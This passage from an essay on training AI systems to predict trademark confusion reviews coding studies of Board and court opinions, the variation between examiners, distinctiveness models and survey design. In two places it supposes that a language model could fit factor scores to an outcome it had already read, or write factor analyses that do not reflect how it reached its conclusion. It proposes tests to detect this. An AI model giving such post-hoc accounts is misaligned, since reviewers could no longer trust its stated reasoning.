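In *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, Beebe (2006) hand-coded all 331 reported federal district court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that made substantial use of a multifactor test. He recorded which factors the judge discussed, which side each factor favoured and who prevailed on confusion.

Beebe found that a single factor could decide a case, although courts typically say that none does. In practice, the owner of the earlier mark lost whenever a judge found that the similarity of the marks did not favour confusion, and nearly always lost when the closeness of the goods did not favour it. A finding of bad faith was also decisive, even in the Second Circuit, which had called intent irrelevant. Surveys, which many lawyers think are the best evidence of confusion, were rare. According to Reichert's summary of the study, a fifth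 of the opinions discussed one and a tenth gave one any credit.

Beebe called the judges' method "fast and frugal", a term from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators for rules of thumb that use a few cues and ignore the rest. Such rules can match or beat a full weighing of the evidence, and Beebe thought the judges' use of them probably showed ingenuity more than limited ability.

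He also found that judges tended to "stampede" the minor factors, bringing them into line with the result, particularly when they found infringement. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants labels. Suppose a judge has decided that MORNDALE infringes because the names and the drinks are so close. She still has to discuss how carefully people buy tea. The evidence would support either answer, and she writes that they buy it in a hurry. A coder who enters "buyer care: favours confusion" has recorded the opinion accurately, but the entry is a poor measure of how carefully people buy tea. A system trained on many such entries would learn that people shop carelessly whenever two marks are alike.

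In *Trademark Confusion Revealed* (2022), Lim hand-coded 188 infringement cases from the five years to October 2021, producing nearly 5,000 data points. He found that courts "economize" by analysing only a handful of factors, or "fold" one factor into another. Courts relied mainly on actual confusion, similarity of the marks and closeness of the goods. Appeal courts affirmed the result in over 80 per cent of the cases they heard, which Lim took as complicity in a "wink-and-nod" practice. The high rate could equally mean that the shortcut usually produces a defensible answer, or that appeal courts defer to trial judges on the facts.

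Lim proposed training AI systems on empirical studies like his. He listed "garbage in, garbage out" and the difficulty of capturing real purchasing conditions among the limits. Courts can also leave gaps in the data by skipping factors they don't need to decide a case. For example, a court may never reach buyer care because the marks have nothing in common. If a coder records that factor as "neutral", the system learns that the court considered buyer care and found that it made no difference.

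### Scoring the Board's opinions with a language model

Hand-coding had limited these studies to a few hundred cases. Reichert used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code 3,999 Board decisions from 2000 to 2025. The model received one opinion at a time, with a prompt that defined the thirteen DuPont factors and told it to find every comparison the Board had analysed. For each factor, it returned a score from −5 (strongly against confusion) to +5 (strongly in favour) and a short supporting quotation. The prompt also told it to flag unusual opinions for a person to inspect. Reichert set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random, to a low 0.2.

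He then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of scores into a probability:

P(confusion) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)).

Here *x*₁ is the score for similarity of the marks, *x*₂ is the score for relatedness of the goods, and the fitting procedure chooses *a* and the weights *b*. The formula classified 99.37 per cent of outcomes correctly with those two scores alone and 99.79 per cent with all thirteen, a difference of about four cases in every thousand. In the thirteen-factor version, the weight on the marks was 1.82, so one extra point of similarity multiplied the odds of a confusion finding by about six. The weight on the goods was 1.62. Reichert could not distinguish the weight on trade channels from zero, although the Board discussed them in 2,659 decisions.

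An even simpler rule did about as well. It predicts confusion if the marks and the goods both favour it, and no confusion otherwise. It was right in 99.52 per cent of the 4,757 comparisons Reichert tested it on.

| What the Board found | Comparisons | Confusion found | Errors by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and goods both favour confusion | 3,405 | 3,386 | 19 |
| Only the marks favour it | 537 | 3 | 3 |
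| Only the goods favour it | 538 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither favours it | 277 | 0 | 0 |

Reichert also reports that none of the 847 decisions with a negative score for the marks found confusion, but the third row of his own breakdown shows one that did. The breakdown also contains only 815 comparisons in which the marks disfavour confusion, fewer than the 847 decisions. Elsewhere he puts confusion findings at roughly 2,400 out of 4,500 comparisons, or 53 per cent, while the rows above add up to 71 per cent. The main pattern still holds, with one exception in 815 comparisons, but the share of confusion findings matters to anyone who uses the data to judge a system.

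In the version published in 2026, Reichert revised the figures and now gives the simple rule 99.55 per cent on 4,651 comparisons. He also cross-validated the regressions, which means fitting the formula on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different parts. The formula then scored 99.46 per cent with two factors and 99.18 per cent with thirteen, because the extra eleven made it fit chance patterns in the data.

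### What 99 per cent accuracy measures

The opinions Claude scored included the Board's conclusions as well as its accounts of the marks and goods. The 99 per cent figure therefore links the Board's stated reasons to its conclusions. It does not show that anyone could have predicted those conclusions in advance from the marks, the goods and the evidence.

In the dispute over KIST and SUNKIST soft drinks, the Board called the marks dissimilar, and the Federal Circuit reversed. The simple rule predicts no confusion from the Board's opinion and confusion from the Federal Circuit's. Both predictions match the rulings, even though they give opposite answers about the same names, because each tribunal had already answered the hard question of whether the names were similar.

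Factor 12, a minor factor covering the extent of possible confusion, shows the same problem in an extreme form. It had a weight of 2.30 in the regression, more than the factors for the marks or the goods, but Reichert rightly dismissed it as tautological because it restates the conclusion. Similarity of the marks is more specific, but it also rests on an overall impression, and a panel that has made up its mind can describe the resemblance more or less firmly to match its decision.

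Reichert has since accepted part of this point. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Thomas A. Reichert in Support of Neither Party* (Reichert, 2026), submitted to the US Supreme Court, allows that factor findings may "narrate" outcomes instead of driving them, and argues that the two-factor structure is there either way. This answer is fair as a description of how tribunals write, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who cannot use a finding that the Board writes only after deciding.

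The checks on the coding have improved too. The working paper described spot checks without giving a rate of agreement. The brief reports that people reviewed 1,002 codings and agreed with 97.11 per cent of them on which way a factor pointed. That is good for such work, but it seems hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the simple rule. If the model got the direction of each main factor wrong 2.89 per cent of the time, regardless of who won, it would code both correctly in only about 94 per cent of true confusion cases (0.9711 × 0.9711), and the rule could not reach 99.5 per cent. Most of the errors may have been on minor factors, or they may have leaned towards the result the model had just read. In the second case, the model would be fitting factors to the outcome, on top of any such fitting by the judges. A developer could test for this by deleting the conclusion from each opinion, scoring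 it again and checking whether the scores change.

Reviewers may be swayed in the same way. In Reichert's design, they could see the model's score in the margin beside a highlighted quotation. This saves them from rereading the whole opinion, but seeing "+4" may make them more likely to agree with it. A stronger check would be to have lawyers code a sample before they see the model's answers.

Cross-validation guards against overfitting, but it doesn't replace a test on later years. Overfitting is a smaller worry for the simple rule, which has no weights to fit. The rule's best outside test so far used federal court opinions. Reichert coded 10,977 of them, dating from 1970 to 2025, after he had found the pattern in the Board's decisions. In the 3,461 comparisons where the court had analysed both main factors, the rule was right 93.50 per cent of the time. That is still high, but the error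 rate is about thirteen times the rate for Board decisions, even though the rule still worked from the court's own findings.

A real forecasting system would have to make those findings itself. Suppose, for illustration, that it matches the Board on the marks 85 per cent of the time and on the goods 90 per cent, and that its errors on the two are independent. It must get both right to catch a true confusion case, so it catches 76.5 per cent of them (0.85 × 0.90) and misses nearly a quarter, although neither component looks bad alone. It also wrongly reports confusion in 13.5 per cent of the cases where the goods are related but the marks are not similar (0.15 × 0.90).

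On the mix of cases in Reichert's table, this system would be right about 81 per cent of the time. A program that labelled every case "confusion" would be right 71 per cent of the time. The independence assumption matters somewhat, because if the errors tended to fall on the same cases, the system could catch up to 85 per cent of true confusion cases, though no pattern of errors would bring that share near 99 per cent.

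Researchers tested earlier trademark systems, including Onomatics and TMSIM-500, on opposition decisions. Those results do not show what current models can do. The method is still useful if the system receives the marks, the goods and the evidence, but not the findings or the outcome. A score from such a test can be compared with the 81 per cent above, unlike Reichert's 99 per cent, which measures something different.

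### Disputes that never reach a ruling

The Board decides an opposition only when an owner objects and neither side gives up. According to Reichert, the Board receives about 6,500 oppositions and 2,200 cancellation petitions each year, and many end in settlement or default. His dataset averages about 160 decisions a year, fewer than one for every fifty filings. The gap would still be large if it excluded filings that had nothing to do with confusion.

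Reichert reports a near-even split between wins and losses, which he explains with a 1984 argument by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. They argued that people with plainly losing cases settle to save the cost of fighting, so the disputes that reach judgment are uncertain and each side wins about half. Reichert considers this an advantage because the dataset should then consist of the close cases where minor factors are most likely to matter.

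His scores make that hard to accept in full. Of the 2,835 decisions for which he plotted both main factors, 678 had the highest possible score for the goods and one of the two highest for the marks, and the Board found confusion likely in all 678. Either the parties litigated clear cases all the way to a decision, or the opinions made close cases seem clear afterwards. Settlement also depends on more than the merits. A company with hundreds of marks to defend may press a weak opposition to discourage others, and a small firm may abandon a good application because it can't afford a lawyer.

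The pairs on a register look quite different from the pairs in the Board's opinions. Most have never been in conflict and never will be, like MORNVALE tea and a tractor called BRISTOW. This changes what a warning from the system is worth. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the share of truly confusing pairs it flags, and *t* its specificity, the share of harmless pairs it leaves alone. If a share *b* of all pairs is confusing, the share of its flags that are right is

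*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)).

If *s* and *t* are both 90 per cent and 53 per cent of pairs are confusing, as in Reichert's text, 91 per cent of the system's flags are right. If the same system screens 10,000 pairs from a register where only 2 per cent are confusing (an invented figure), it flags 180 of the 200 confusing pairs and 980 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right.

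In practice, specificity would rise above 90 per cent, because a tractor and a tea are easier to tell apart than two contested drinks. If it reached 99.9 per cent, about 95 per cent of the flags would be right even on the register. So the developer has to measure specificity on ordinary pairs, but rulings provide almost no labels for them. The absence of a dispute is a weak substitute for a ruling, because the tea company may not have noticed MORNDALE, or may have noticed it and signed an agreement.

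The share of rulings that find confusion also varies with the type of proceeding. TTABlog's *What is the Likelihood of TTAB Affirmance of a Section 2(d) Refusal?* (2015) counted 242 Board decisions in 2014 on appeals from examiners' refusals for likelihood of confusion. The Board upheld the examiner in 221 of them (91 per cent), compared with 84 per cent the year before. A program that always predicted affirmance would therefore have been 91 per cent accurate in 2014. An accuracy figure for such appeals means little without that baseline, and a system tuned on them would predict confusion far too often in oppositions.

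### Thirteen factors in doctrine, two in practice

If the Board says it weighs thirteen factors but its results follow two, a developer has to decide whether to copy the stated test or the practice. Reichert thinks the law should move towards the practice. In January 2026 he told the news service MLex, "If one and two are satisfied, the rest is mere recital." In his view, firms waste money on evidence that changes nothing, including surveys that cost between $30,000 and $150,000. He also cites Fuller's principle that officials should apply the rules they announce. A small business that read the *DuPont* list would wrongly conclude that a survey or proof of intent might change the outcome.

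The gap between doctrine and practice is narrower than it may seem. The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board (TTAB) calls the similarity of the marks and of the goods "two key considerations" in any analysis of confusion. Tushnet (2025), in *Reading list and comments*, noted that the trademark lawyer John Welch had long estimated that these two factors predict 95 per cent of Board outcomes.

Tushnet, a trademark scholar, found the study potentially very useful but objected to how it moves between the Board and the courts. Evidence of intent or of actual confusion seldom comes up before the Board, and she thought Reichert had understated how much intent mattered in Beebe's results. In Reichert's data, evidence of actual confusion pointed one way or the other in only 16.3 per cent of comparisons. A factor that rarely appears can't improve overall accuracy much, even if it decides the cases where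 it is present. Reichert (2026) seems to have moved towards a similar view, summarising a study still in progress as showing that the legal standard carries over from one forum to the other "but the evidence does not".

A regression weight close to zero does not necessarily mean that the Board ignores a factor, because the Board may have used the evidence earlier, in deciding how similar the marks are. If dozens of drinks have names beginning with MORN-, shoppers learn to look at the rest of the word, and the Board may rate MORNVALE and MORNDALE as less alike for that reason. Lim called this folding. Factor 6, the number of similar marks in use, would then have nothing left to explain in the regression. A developer who therefore removed the other MORN- names from the system's input would be discarding evidence that the similarity finding depended on.

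Sometimes the Board openly relies on the minor factors to reach a different result. It found no confusion over EL BURRO for restaurants, although the services were identical, because eleven other Mexican restaurants used the name. It found confusion between TREK bicycles and TREK snack bars, despite a score of −3 for the goods, because people who saw the bars in a bike shop would assume a link. A lawyer is most likely to need help with cases like these, and a two-factor system would get both wrong. Such cases are so rare at the Board that the errors would barely lower the system's overall score.

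They are more common in court. When Reichert added fame and a simple count of five secondary factors to the two-factor rule, its accuracy on the federal comparisons rose from 93.50 to 96.50 per cent, which removed nearly half of its errors. Some of that gain may come from stampeding, since a judge who has decided against confusion will tend to describe the minor factors accordingly. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges merely recite these factors. Under the proposal in Reichert's brief, similar marks on related goods would create a presumption of confusion, which the secondary factors could rebut if more of them pointed against confusion than in favour.

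A system that forecasts rulings should copy how tribunals decide in practice, so the developer should train it on outcomes and let the data set the weights, while keeping all the evidence as input. A system that drafts decisions must give priority to the stated doctrine. In *In re Guild Mortgage Co.* (2019), the Federal Circuit set aside a Board ruling that had not discussed factor 8, the time two marks had spent in the market without known confusion, even though the two firms had coexisted for over forty years. A drafting tool that used only the marks and the goods as input would repeat the Board's mistake in every case with such a history.

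Requiring the tool to write a paragraph on each factor would not be enough to fix this. A model trained on the Board's opinions could learn to reach its answer from the marks and the goods and then write eleven paragraphs to fit that answer, as Beebe's judges did. A reviewer can check for this by changing the evidence while keeping the marks the same. If adding evidence of forty years of peaceful coexistence never changes the tool's conclusion, even in close cases, the tool's paragraph about coexistence does not reflect how it reached that conclusion.

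Whichever version of the standard a developer copies may change. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *RiseandShine Corp. v. PepsiCo, Inc.*, on whether the strength of a mark is a question of fact, as twelve circuits hold, or one of law, as the Second Circuit does. In his brief in that case, Reichert urged the Court to also state how the factors combine. He also found that judges, not juries, had made 97.96 per cent of the confusion decisions in his federal collection. Labels drawn from written opinions therefore almost entirely reflect judges' decisions, and they would provide very little information about how juries decide if a new rule sent more of these cases to them.

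## Using examiners' decisions as labels

Published opinions cover only the disputes that parties fought to a decision. Examiners decide everything else, and in far greater numbers. They list the problems with an application in a letter called an office action. GleanMark, a trademark software company, counted 117,225 office actions in *Final Refusals Fell Every Month of Q2* (2026), or about 9,000 a week. Reichert's collection of 25 years of Board decisions is less than half that size. The USPTO distinguishes requirements, such as clarifying the list of goods, from refusals on legal grounds. Likelihood of confusion was the main refusal in 48 per cent of the 23,205 applicant responses that GleanMark analysed.

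These files also represent everyday practice better than opinions do. Gerhardt and Lee (The Trademark Reporter, 2022) note that most applications receive at least one office action, while only about 3 per cent face an opposition.

### What refusals and approvals record

When an examiner refuses a mark for likelihood of confusion, she identifies the earlier mark that blocks it. Gerben Law's *USPTO Trademark Office Actions*, a guide for applicants, explains how to find the earlier mark's registration number in the refusal letter and look it up. A developer can do the same for thousands of letters and get from each one a pair of marks, two lists of goods and the label "confusion likely".

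The examiner's first letter is provisional, however. Suppose she refuses MORNDALE for coffee because of MORNVALE for tea. The roaster then limits his application to coffee sold in bulk to restaurants, and she approves it. Both decisions are usable labels, but for different lists of goods. If he had instead persuaded her by argument, without changing the application, the refusal would be a label she had withdrawn. The developer therefore needs every version of the application, with dates.

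Approvals are harder to use, because the examiner doesn't list the earlier marks she considered. She may have compared MORNDALE with MORNVALE and found them different enough, missed MORNVALE in her search, or accepted a consent agreement from the tea company. The lawyers' association LAIPLA reports a Board case about WOODY WHEAT for beer, in which the applicant pointed out that two other WOODY beer marks with different owners were already on the register. The Board was not persuaded, because it had no evidence of why the office had allowed the later of the two and because examiners' earlier decisions do not bind it.

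The developer has to infer the negative labels, the pairs for which the answer is "no confusion". Pairs drawn at random from the register are nearly always true negatives, but they are too easy, such as a mark for tea paired with an unrelated mark for tractors. Similar marks that coexist on the register for related goods make harder examples, but some of them will have been registered by mistake. The best negatives are probably pairs in which an examiner cited the earlier mark and then withdrew the citation after argument, with no change to the goods and no consent on file, because the examiner must have considered the pair.

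Treating every uncited mark as harmless has a predictable effect. Suppose examiners cite a share *c* of the earlier marks they would find conflicting if someone showed them the pair, and never cite any others. A model trained to separate cited from uncited pairs then learns

P(cited) = *c* × P(conflict).

If examiners catch 80 per cent of conflicts (*c* = 0.8, an invented figure), the model gives a pair with an even chance of conflict a score of 40 per cent. Dividing by *c* corrects this, but only if examiners miss all kinds of conflict equally often. Beebe, Fromer and Stein argue in *Trademark Law's View of the Image* that searches for similar image marks favour what a picture shows over how it looks. If so, two logos that look alike but depict different things would seldom reach an examiner together, and the model would learn that such logos don't conflict.

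### How far examiners differ

Frakes and Wasserman measured how much an applicant's chances depend on the examiner. They used 7.8 million applications from 1982 onwards, handled by 1,308 examiners who averaged about 6,000 each. The office assigns applications to examiners at random. Until November 2002, it first sorted them by goods and services into seventeen groups called law offices, then assigned them at random within each group. With random assignment, examiners should receive similar mixes of strong and weak applications, so large differences in their results suggest that the examiners themselves differ.

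Under the USPTO's *Change in Co-Pending Application Policy*, up to ten pending applications from the same applicant go to one examiner. This should hardly affect averages over thousands of files, but a developer shouldn't count ten such decisions as ten independent opinions.

Frakes and Wasserman adjusted each examiner's rates for filing year, type of mark, legal basis of the application, format (plain text, stylised text or design) and the 45 classes of goods and services, to remove any remaining differences in caseload. The standard deviations below measure how far a typical examiner is from the mean, in percentage points.

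| Share of applications reviewed | Mean across examiners | Standard deviation | Standard deviation after adjustment | 2nd to 98th percentile of examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 78.3% | 11.5 | 11.2 | 56% to 100% |
| Published without any earlier refusal | 40.5% | 16.1 | 15.0 | 11% to 84% |
| Registered | 57.9% | 13.6 | 12.3 | Not reported |
| Successfully opposed | 0.7% | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0% to 2.2% |

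Chance cannot explain the spread in publication rates. If every examiner had the same underlying rate of 78.3 per cent, the rates of examiners with 6,000 files each would typically vary by about half a percentage point. Frakes and Wasserman confirmed this by giving each application a random outcome and recalculating the rates, which then clustered far more tightly. Relative to the mean, examiners' publication rates varied as much in the 2010s as in the 1980s.

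The figures for the extremes need more caution. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, one examiner in fifty publishes almost everything. They write that one applicant in fifty would draw such an examiner, but the share may be smaller because their percentiles count each examiner equally, however few files she handled. They acknowledge that weighting by caseload shrinks the clusters at 0 and 100 per cent.

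Differences in examiners' general leniency account for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in whether applications are published. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.170 for publication. The variance between examiners is 0.115², or 0.013. An 8 per cent share is large given that leniency should not affect the outcome at all, but a model given only the examiner's name would still predict publication poorly.

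The other outcomes are less direct measures of an examiner's judgment. A published application may never be registered, because an applicant who filed before using the mark must later prove use. Successful oppositions depend on whether anyone objects, and an examiner who approves more marks gives opponents more marks to oppose. The spread in the opposition row also grows after adjustment, from 0.6 to 2.2 points, which makes that row an unreliable basis for ranking examiners.

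These rates combine all grounds of refusal, so they don't measure disagreement about confusion alone. An examiner who is strict about descriptive words and relaxed about similar marks could have the same publication rate as a colleague with the opposite habits. A developer could measure disagreement about confusion more closely by counting how often each examiner refuses an application on that ground.

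Even those counts would not show how often two examiners disagree about the same file. If one would publish 67 per cent of a set of applications and another 90 per cent, they could disagree on anywhere from 23 to 43 per cent of them. Two examiners who would each publish 78 per cent could agree on every file or disagree on as many as 44 per cent.

### Two answers on THE VEGAN BUTCHER

*'Huge victory' for small businesses as Nestlé drops effort* (Diab, 2021) reports that the owners of a Minneapolis shop called The Herbivorous Butcher filed the refused application for THE VEGAN BUTCHER in August 2017. Sweet Earth, a company that Nestlé had bought, filed the approved one in 2018, and the office issued a notice of publication in February 2019. The shop owners opposed Sweet Earth's application that June, arguing that the phrase was merely descriptive, as the office had argued when it refused theirs.

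Nobody resolved the contradiction. The docket in GleanMark's *TTAB Oppositions 91249205* shows that Sweet Earth withdrew its application in November 2020 and that the Board dismissed the opposition two months later. A program that treats "opposition dismissed" as a win for the applicant would wrongly record that Sweet Earth's mark had survived.

Frakes and Wasserman also describe a study by Beebe and Fromer of 1,901 marks that the office refused as immoral or scandalous, a ground the Supreme Court has since struck down. In 114 of these cases, the office also said it had already registered a very similar mark for very similar goods. For example, it refused FUK!T for clothing both as scandalous and as too close to the registered clothing mark PHUKIT.

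### A model trained on office decisions

*Automating Abercrombie* (Adarsh, Ash and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to predict whether an examiner would treat a mark as inherently distinctive, meaning suggestive, arbitrary or fanciful on the Abercrombie scale. It faced the same problem of turning office records into labels, though it did not try to predict confusion.

The register doesn't show where a mark falls on the scale, so the team combined it with the text of 2.2 million office actions and used a program to search them for examiners' standard phrases. They labelled a mark "not distinctive" if an examiner had refused it as descriptive or generic and the refusal kept it from publication, if the applicant had relied on evidence that buyers had come to see it as a brand, or if it was on the Supplemental Register, a secondary list for marks that are not yet distinctive. They labelled most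 other marks "distinctive", including those refused only for confusion with an earlier mark.

That last step treats an examiner's silence about descriptiveness as a finding. This is fairly safe because the USPTO's *Procedure for Examining Applications* (2007) requires the initial examination to be complete, and the question concerns only the mark she is examining. The same inference would be much weaker for likelihood of confusion, because her silence would have to count as a judgment on each of the roughly 2.4 million registrations active in 2018.

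These rules give the two VEGAN BUTCHER applications opposite labels. Their filing dates would put the refused one in the training data and the published one in the data used to tune the model. Tuning would therefore penalise the model for applying what it had learned from the first examiner's decision.

The team used about 1.5 million applications filed from 2012 to 2019, leaving out images and marks of five or more words. They trained two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on filings up to 2017 and tested them on 264,000 from 2019. Both models had already been trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. Their input was the mark, the description of goods, the class, and details such as a translation or alternative spelling.

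Both models agreed with the office 86 per cent of the time. But 84 per cent of the test marks were distinctive, so a program that always answered "distinctive" would have done almost as well. Among 1,000 marks in the same proportions, about 160 would be non-distinctive. RoBERTa, the better model, would catch about 43 of these and miss 117, or nearly three-quarters. It would also wrongly flag around 20 distinctive marks.

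DistilBERT's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often marks turned out to be distinctive. It gave 46 per cent of marks a probability above 0.9, and 93 per cent of those were distinctive. It rarely made strong predictions that a mark was not distinctive, with only 0.3 per cent of marks below 0.1. For a calibrated model, a score of 50 per cent means that a mark is equally likely to be distinctive or not. Adarsh and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that when the model returns 50 per cent, a user can take its confidence to be about 86 per cent. The 86 per cent is an average over all marks that scored above 50 per cent, including the easy ones.

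To see what the model had learned, the team tested the same mark on different goods. WATERMELON scored 0.67 for computer hardware and 0.49 for fruit distribution, so the model had learned that distinctiveness depends on the goods. An invented anagram, EMERLWONAT, scored 0.66 for fruit distribution. The team considered this a success, but the score is well below the 84 per cent average for all marks, even though a meaningless coined word should be among the easiest cases. The model's scores moved in the right direction, but it had not learned how clear such cases are.

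In an appendix to the preprint of *Automating Abercrombie*, DistilBERT's performance depended on which label it predicted. The appendix reports AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. DistilBERT's AUC was 0.76 for distinctiveness, 0.72 for publication and 0.69 for registration. It did worse on labels that combined more of the reasons an application can fail.

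The same appendix tests the model on 516 marks whose distinctiveness federal courts had decided. The courts had found about half of them distinctive. The model was right 58 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.60, and the accuracy figure is inflated because the team chose the cut-off using the same cases. Litigated marks are probably harder to classify, and courts see evidence that the model never received. Still, a model trained on examiners' decisions would give a lawyer little help in predicting a court's view.

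A later method avoids office decisions altogether. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* describes how Xu and Ashley (2025) had language models judge which of two marks was more distinctive, using invented marks from each Abercrombie category as reference points. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each mark *i* a score *s*ᵢ such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*ᵢ + e^*s*ⱼ).

This produces a continuous scale instead of a yes or no. But *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects that such systems, like the one trained on office actions, inherit the limits of the judgments they learn from. Labels from a language model also lack the official standing of examiners' decisions.

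### Ways to combine examiners

The simplest remedy for inconsistent examiners is to average over them, which a model does automatically when it is trained on everyone's decisions. If similar files went to many examiners at random, individual quirks largely cancel out, and the model's probability approximates the share of examiners who would refuse. The roaster needs this forecast because he doesn't yet know who will get his file. However, averaging preserves any mistake that most examiners share. It also depends on the model recognising which files are truly alike, which is hard when one letter in a name can decide the outcome.

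Another approach is to model each examiner separately:

log(P / (1 − P)) = *f*(*x*) + *u*.

Here P is the probability of refusal, *f*(*x*) depends on the application, and *u* is the examiner's strictness, with 0 for a typical examiner. If a typical examiner has an even chance of refusing MORNDALE, one with *u* = 0.7 would refuse it about 67 per cent of the time. Knowing *u* helps an applicant whose file already has an examiner. GleanMark advertises a simpler version in *USPTO Research*, a search for the assigned examiner's past letters that raised the same issues in applications that were later registered. A developer can also use the formula to keep differences in strictness out of the predictions, by estimating each examiner's *u* and then setting it to 0 when predicting.

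One number per examiner captures only general strictness. An examiner may be strict about similar-sounding marks but relaxed about related goods, and estimating each habit separately would leave few files for each estimate. Copying individual examiners would also be indefensible in a system that drafts decisions, since an applicant has no reason to accept a stricter test because of which examiner received the file.

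A developer could instead give senior examiners' decisions more weight. Seniority is easy to estimate from the dates of an examiner's decisions, and experience ought to help. But Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners' decisions varied with the year they were hired, and linked this to the culture in which each group trained. Giving senior examiners more weight might therefore favour the habits of a particular decade. It would be better to check first whether senior examiners agree with one another more than junior ones do.

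Survival on appeal has a stronger legal basis, because the Board outranks the examiner, but the Board reviews few of the examiner's decisions. The search company Corsearch, citing the TTABlog, reports that the Board decided 219 appeals from confusion refusals in 2023 and affirmed 85.8 per cent, which is about 188 affirmed refusals and 31 reversals. The reversals are valuable because most should be negative labels for pairs that somebody actually compared, but 31 a year is very few. Under the USPTO's *Trademark Trial and Appeal Board Manual of Procedure* (2025), applicants appeal from final refusals, so these appeals never test an approval. Oppositions do, but only when an owner objects. Appeal results are therefore better for checking a model than for weighting millions of labels.

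The most informative remedy is to have several examiners decide the same file independently. Frakes and Wasserman could not observe such decisions because each application in their data had one examiner. A panel can be asked only whether a specified pair is likely to cause confusion, so a "no" is a real negative label. It can also review pairs that nobody cited, which would give an estimate of *c*, the share of conflicts that examiners catch. The examiners should not see the original decision or each other's answers.

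The main objection to collecting extra opinions is that each one takes time from an office with a backlog. Examiners may also behave differently when they know that no real application depends on their answer. But measuring disagreement does not require large panels. If two examiners each decided the same 1,000 pairs and disagreed on 30 per cent, the standard error of that rate would be only about 1.5 percentage points. The developer could then send the disputed pairs to more examiners and record the share who gave each answer as a soft label.

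For most projects, it makes sense to train on the office's ordinary decisions, adjusted for examiners' strictness, and use the panel's decisions only for testing. A few thousand panel decisions would be too few to replace the millions in the files, but when a model's output differs from one examiner's decision, they would show whether the output is wrong or whether other examiners would reach the same result.

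## Measuring what consumers perceive

A panel of examiners can show how officials divide over MORNDALE, but the legal test depends on what shoppers would think. Diamond and Franklyn recount in *Trademark Surveys* that each side in early US trademark suits called hand-picked consumers to describe their reactions. Litigants now mostly use surveys, in which a sampling plan determines who takes part, everyone answers the same questions, and respondents don't know who is paying for the survey. Survey results are therefore an obvious source of labels, although they depend heavily on the survey's design.

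### The Eveready and Squirt designs

Most US confusion surveys follow one of two designs. One, the Eveready design, comes from a 1976 Seventh Circuit case between Union Carbide, which made EVEREADY batteries, and a company that sold EVER-READY lamps. Interviewers showed people a lamp and asked who put it out, why they thought so, and what else that company made. Hardly anyone named Union Carbide, but more than half named its products, such as batteries and flashlights. The court accepted this as evidence of confusion because buyers can have a single company in mind without knowing its name.

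To test MORNDALE this way, an interviewer would show coffee buyers a bag of the roaster's coffee without mentioning MORNVALE. Anyone who answered "the people who make MORNVALE tea" would count as confused. People who have never heard of the tea cannot give that answer, so the design suits well-known earlier marks. Jonathan Zhang, in *Designing Reliable Lanham Act Surveys*, recommends this design when the earlier mark is well known and shoppers don't see the two products side by side.

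The Squirt design comes from a 1980 Eighth Circuit case about the soft drinks SQUIRT and QUIRST. Respondents see or hear both marks, often among several others, and say whether the products come from the same company or different ones. Jonathan Zhang recommends this design when shoppers are likely to encounter the marks together, as they might on a supermarket shelf. It works even if the earlier mark is obscure. But if shoppers would never see the two products together, the survey prompts a direct comparison that they would not make.

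If few people knew MORNVALE, an Eveready survey might find almost no confusion while a Squirt survey found a lot. A dataset that records only "survey: 18 per cent" therefore omits the survey format, which is essential for interpreting the result.

The survey must also question the right people, normally potential buyers of the later firm's product. The National Law Review reports that in a dispute over the name Voice of America, the survey expert Bruce Isaacson interviewed adults who had visited a website for political or economic news or commentary in the past month. The point at which a survey tests confusion also matters. In *Deckers Outdoor Corporation v. Last*, one side tried to exclude a survey because it tested confusion only at the point of sale, but the court was not persuaded.

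### Test group, control group and net confusion

Some coffee buyers would name the tea company no matter which bag they saw, because they were guessing or it was the first drinks brand they thought of. To measure this background rate, researchers show a control group a similar product without the feature in dispute. Here, the control could be the same bag with the name BRAYFIELD.

Suppose each group has 300 people, as in a survey for a false-advertising suit against Under Armour that *materiality survey is in* (2025) describes. In the test group, 81 people (27 per cent) name the tea company or its products. In the control group, 27 people (9 per cent) do. Net confusion is the difference:

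27% − 9% = 18%.

The standard error of that difference is

√(0.27 × 0.73 / 300 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 300) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 12 to 24 per cent, and it covers only the luck of the draw in choosing respondents.

The choice of control can change the result by more than that. Suppose the researchers had used MORNFIELD, and 20 per cent of the control group had named the tea company. Net confusion would fall to 7 per cent, although MORNDALE had not changed. The researchers have to take a position on a legal question when they choose the control, because MORNFIELD is fairer if every drinks firm is free to use MORN-, and BRAYFIELD is fairer if the tea company may object to that syllable.

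DeRosia's *Fixing Ever-ready* reports four studies in which seemingly subtle changes to the wording of the Eveready questions had a consistent and surprisingly large effect on the results. Another problem is that surveys often use terms from the statute, asking whether a product has a "connection" or "affiliation" with another company, without explaining what those words mean in law.

A shopper who sees Poppi Lemon-Lime and thinks of Sprite might truthfully say there is a connection without believing that the same firm makes both. At a scholars' conference in August 2026, Tushnet presented work with Chris Sprigman and Stephan Tontrup on this problem. According to the session notes, *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception* (2026), they propose first training respondents in the legal meanings of terms such as "connection" and letting them answer that a product merely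 refers to the trademark or its owner. At the same session, Rothman described a small survey in which people used everyday definitions of these terms.

### How much confusion is enough

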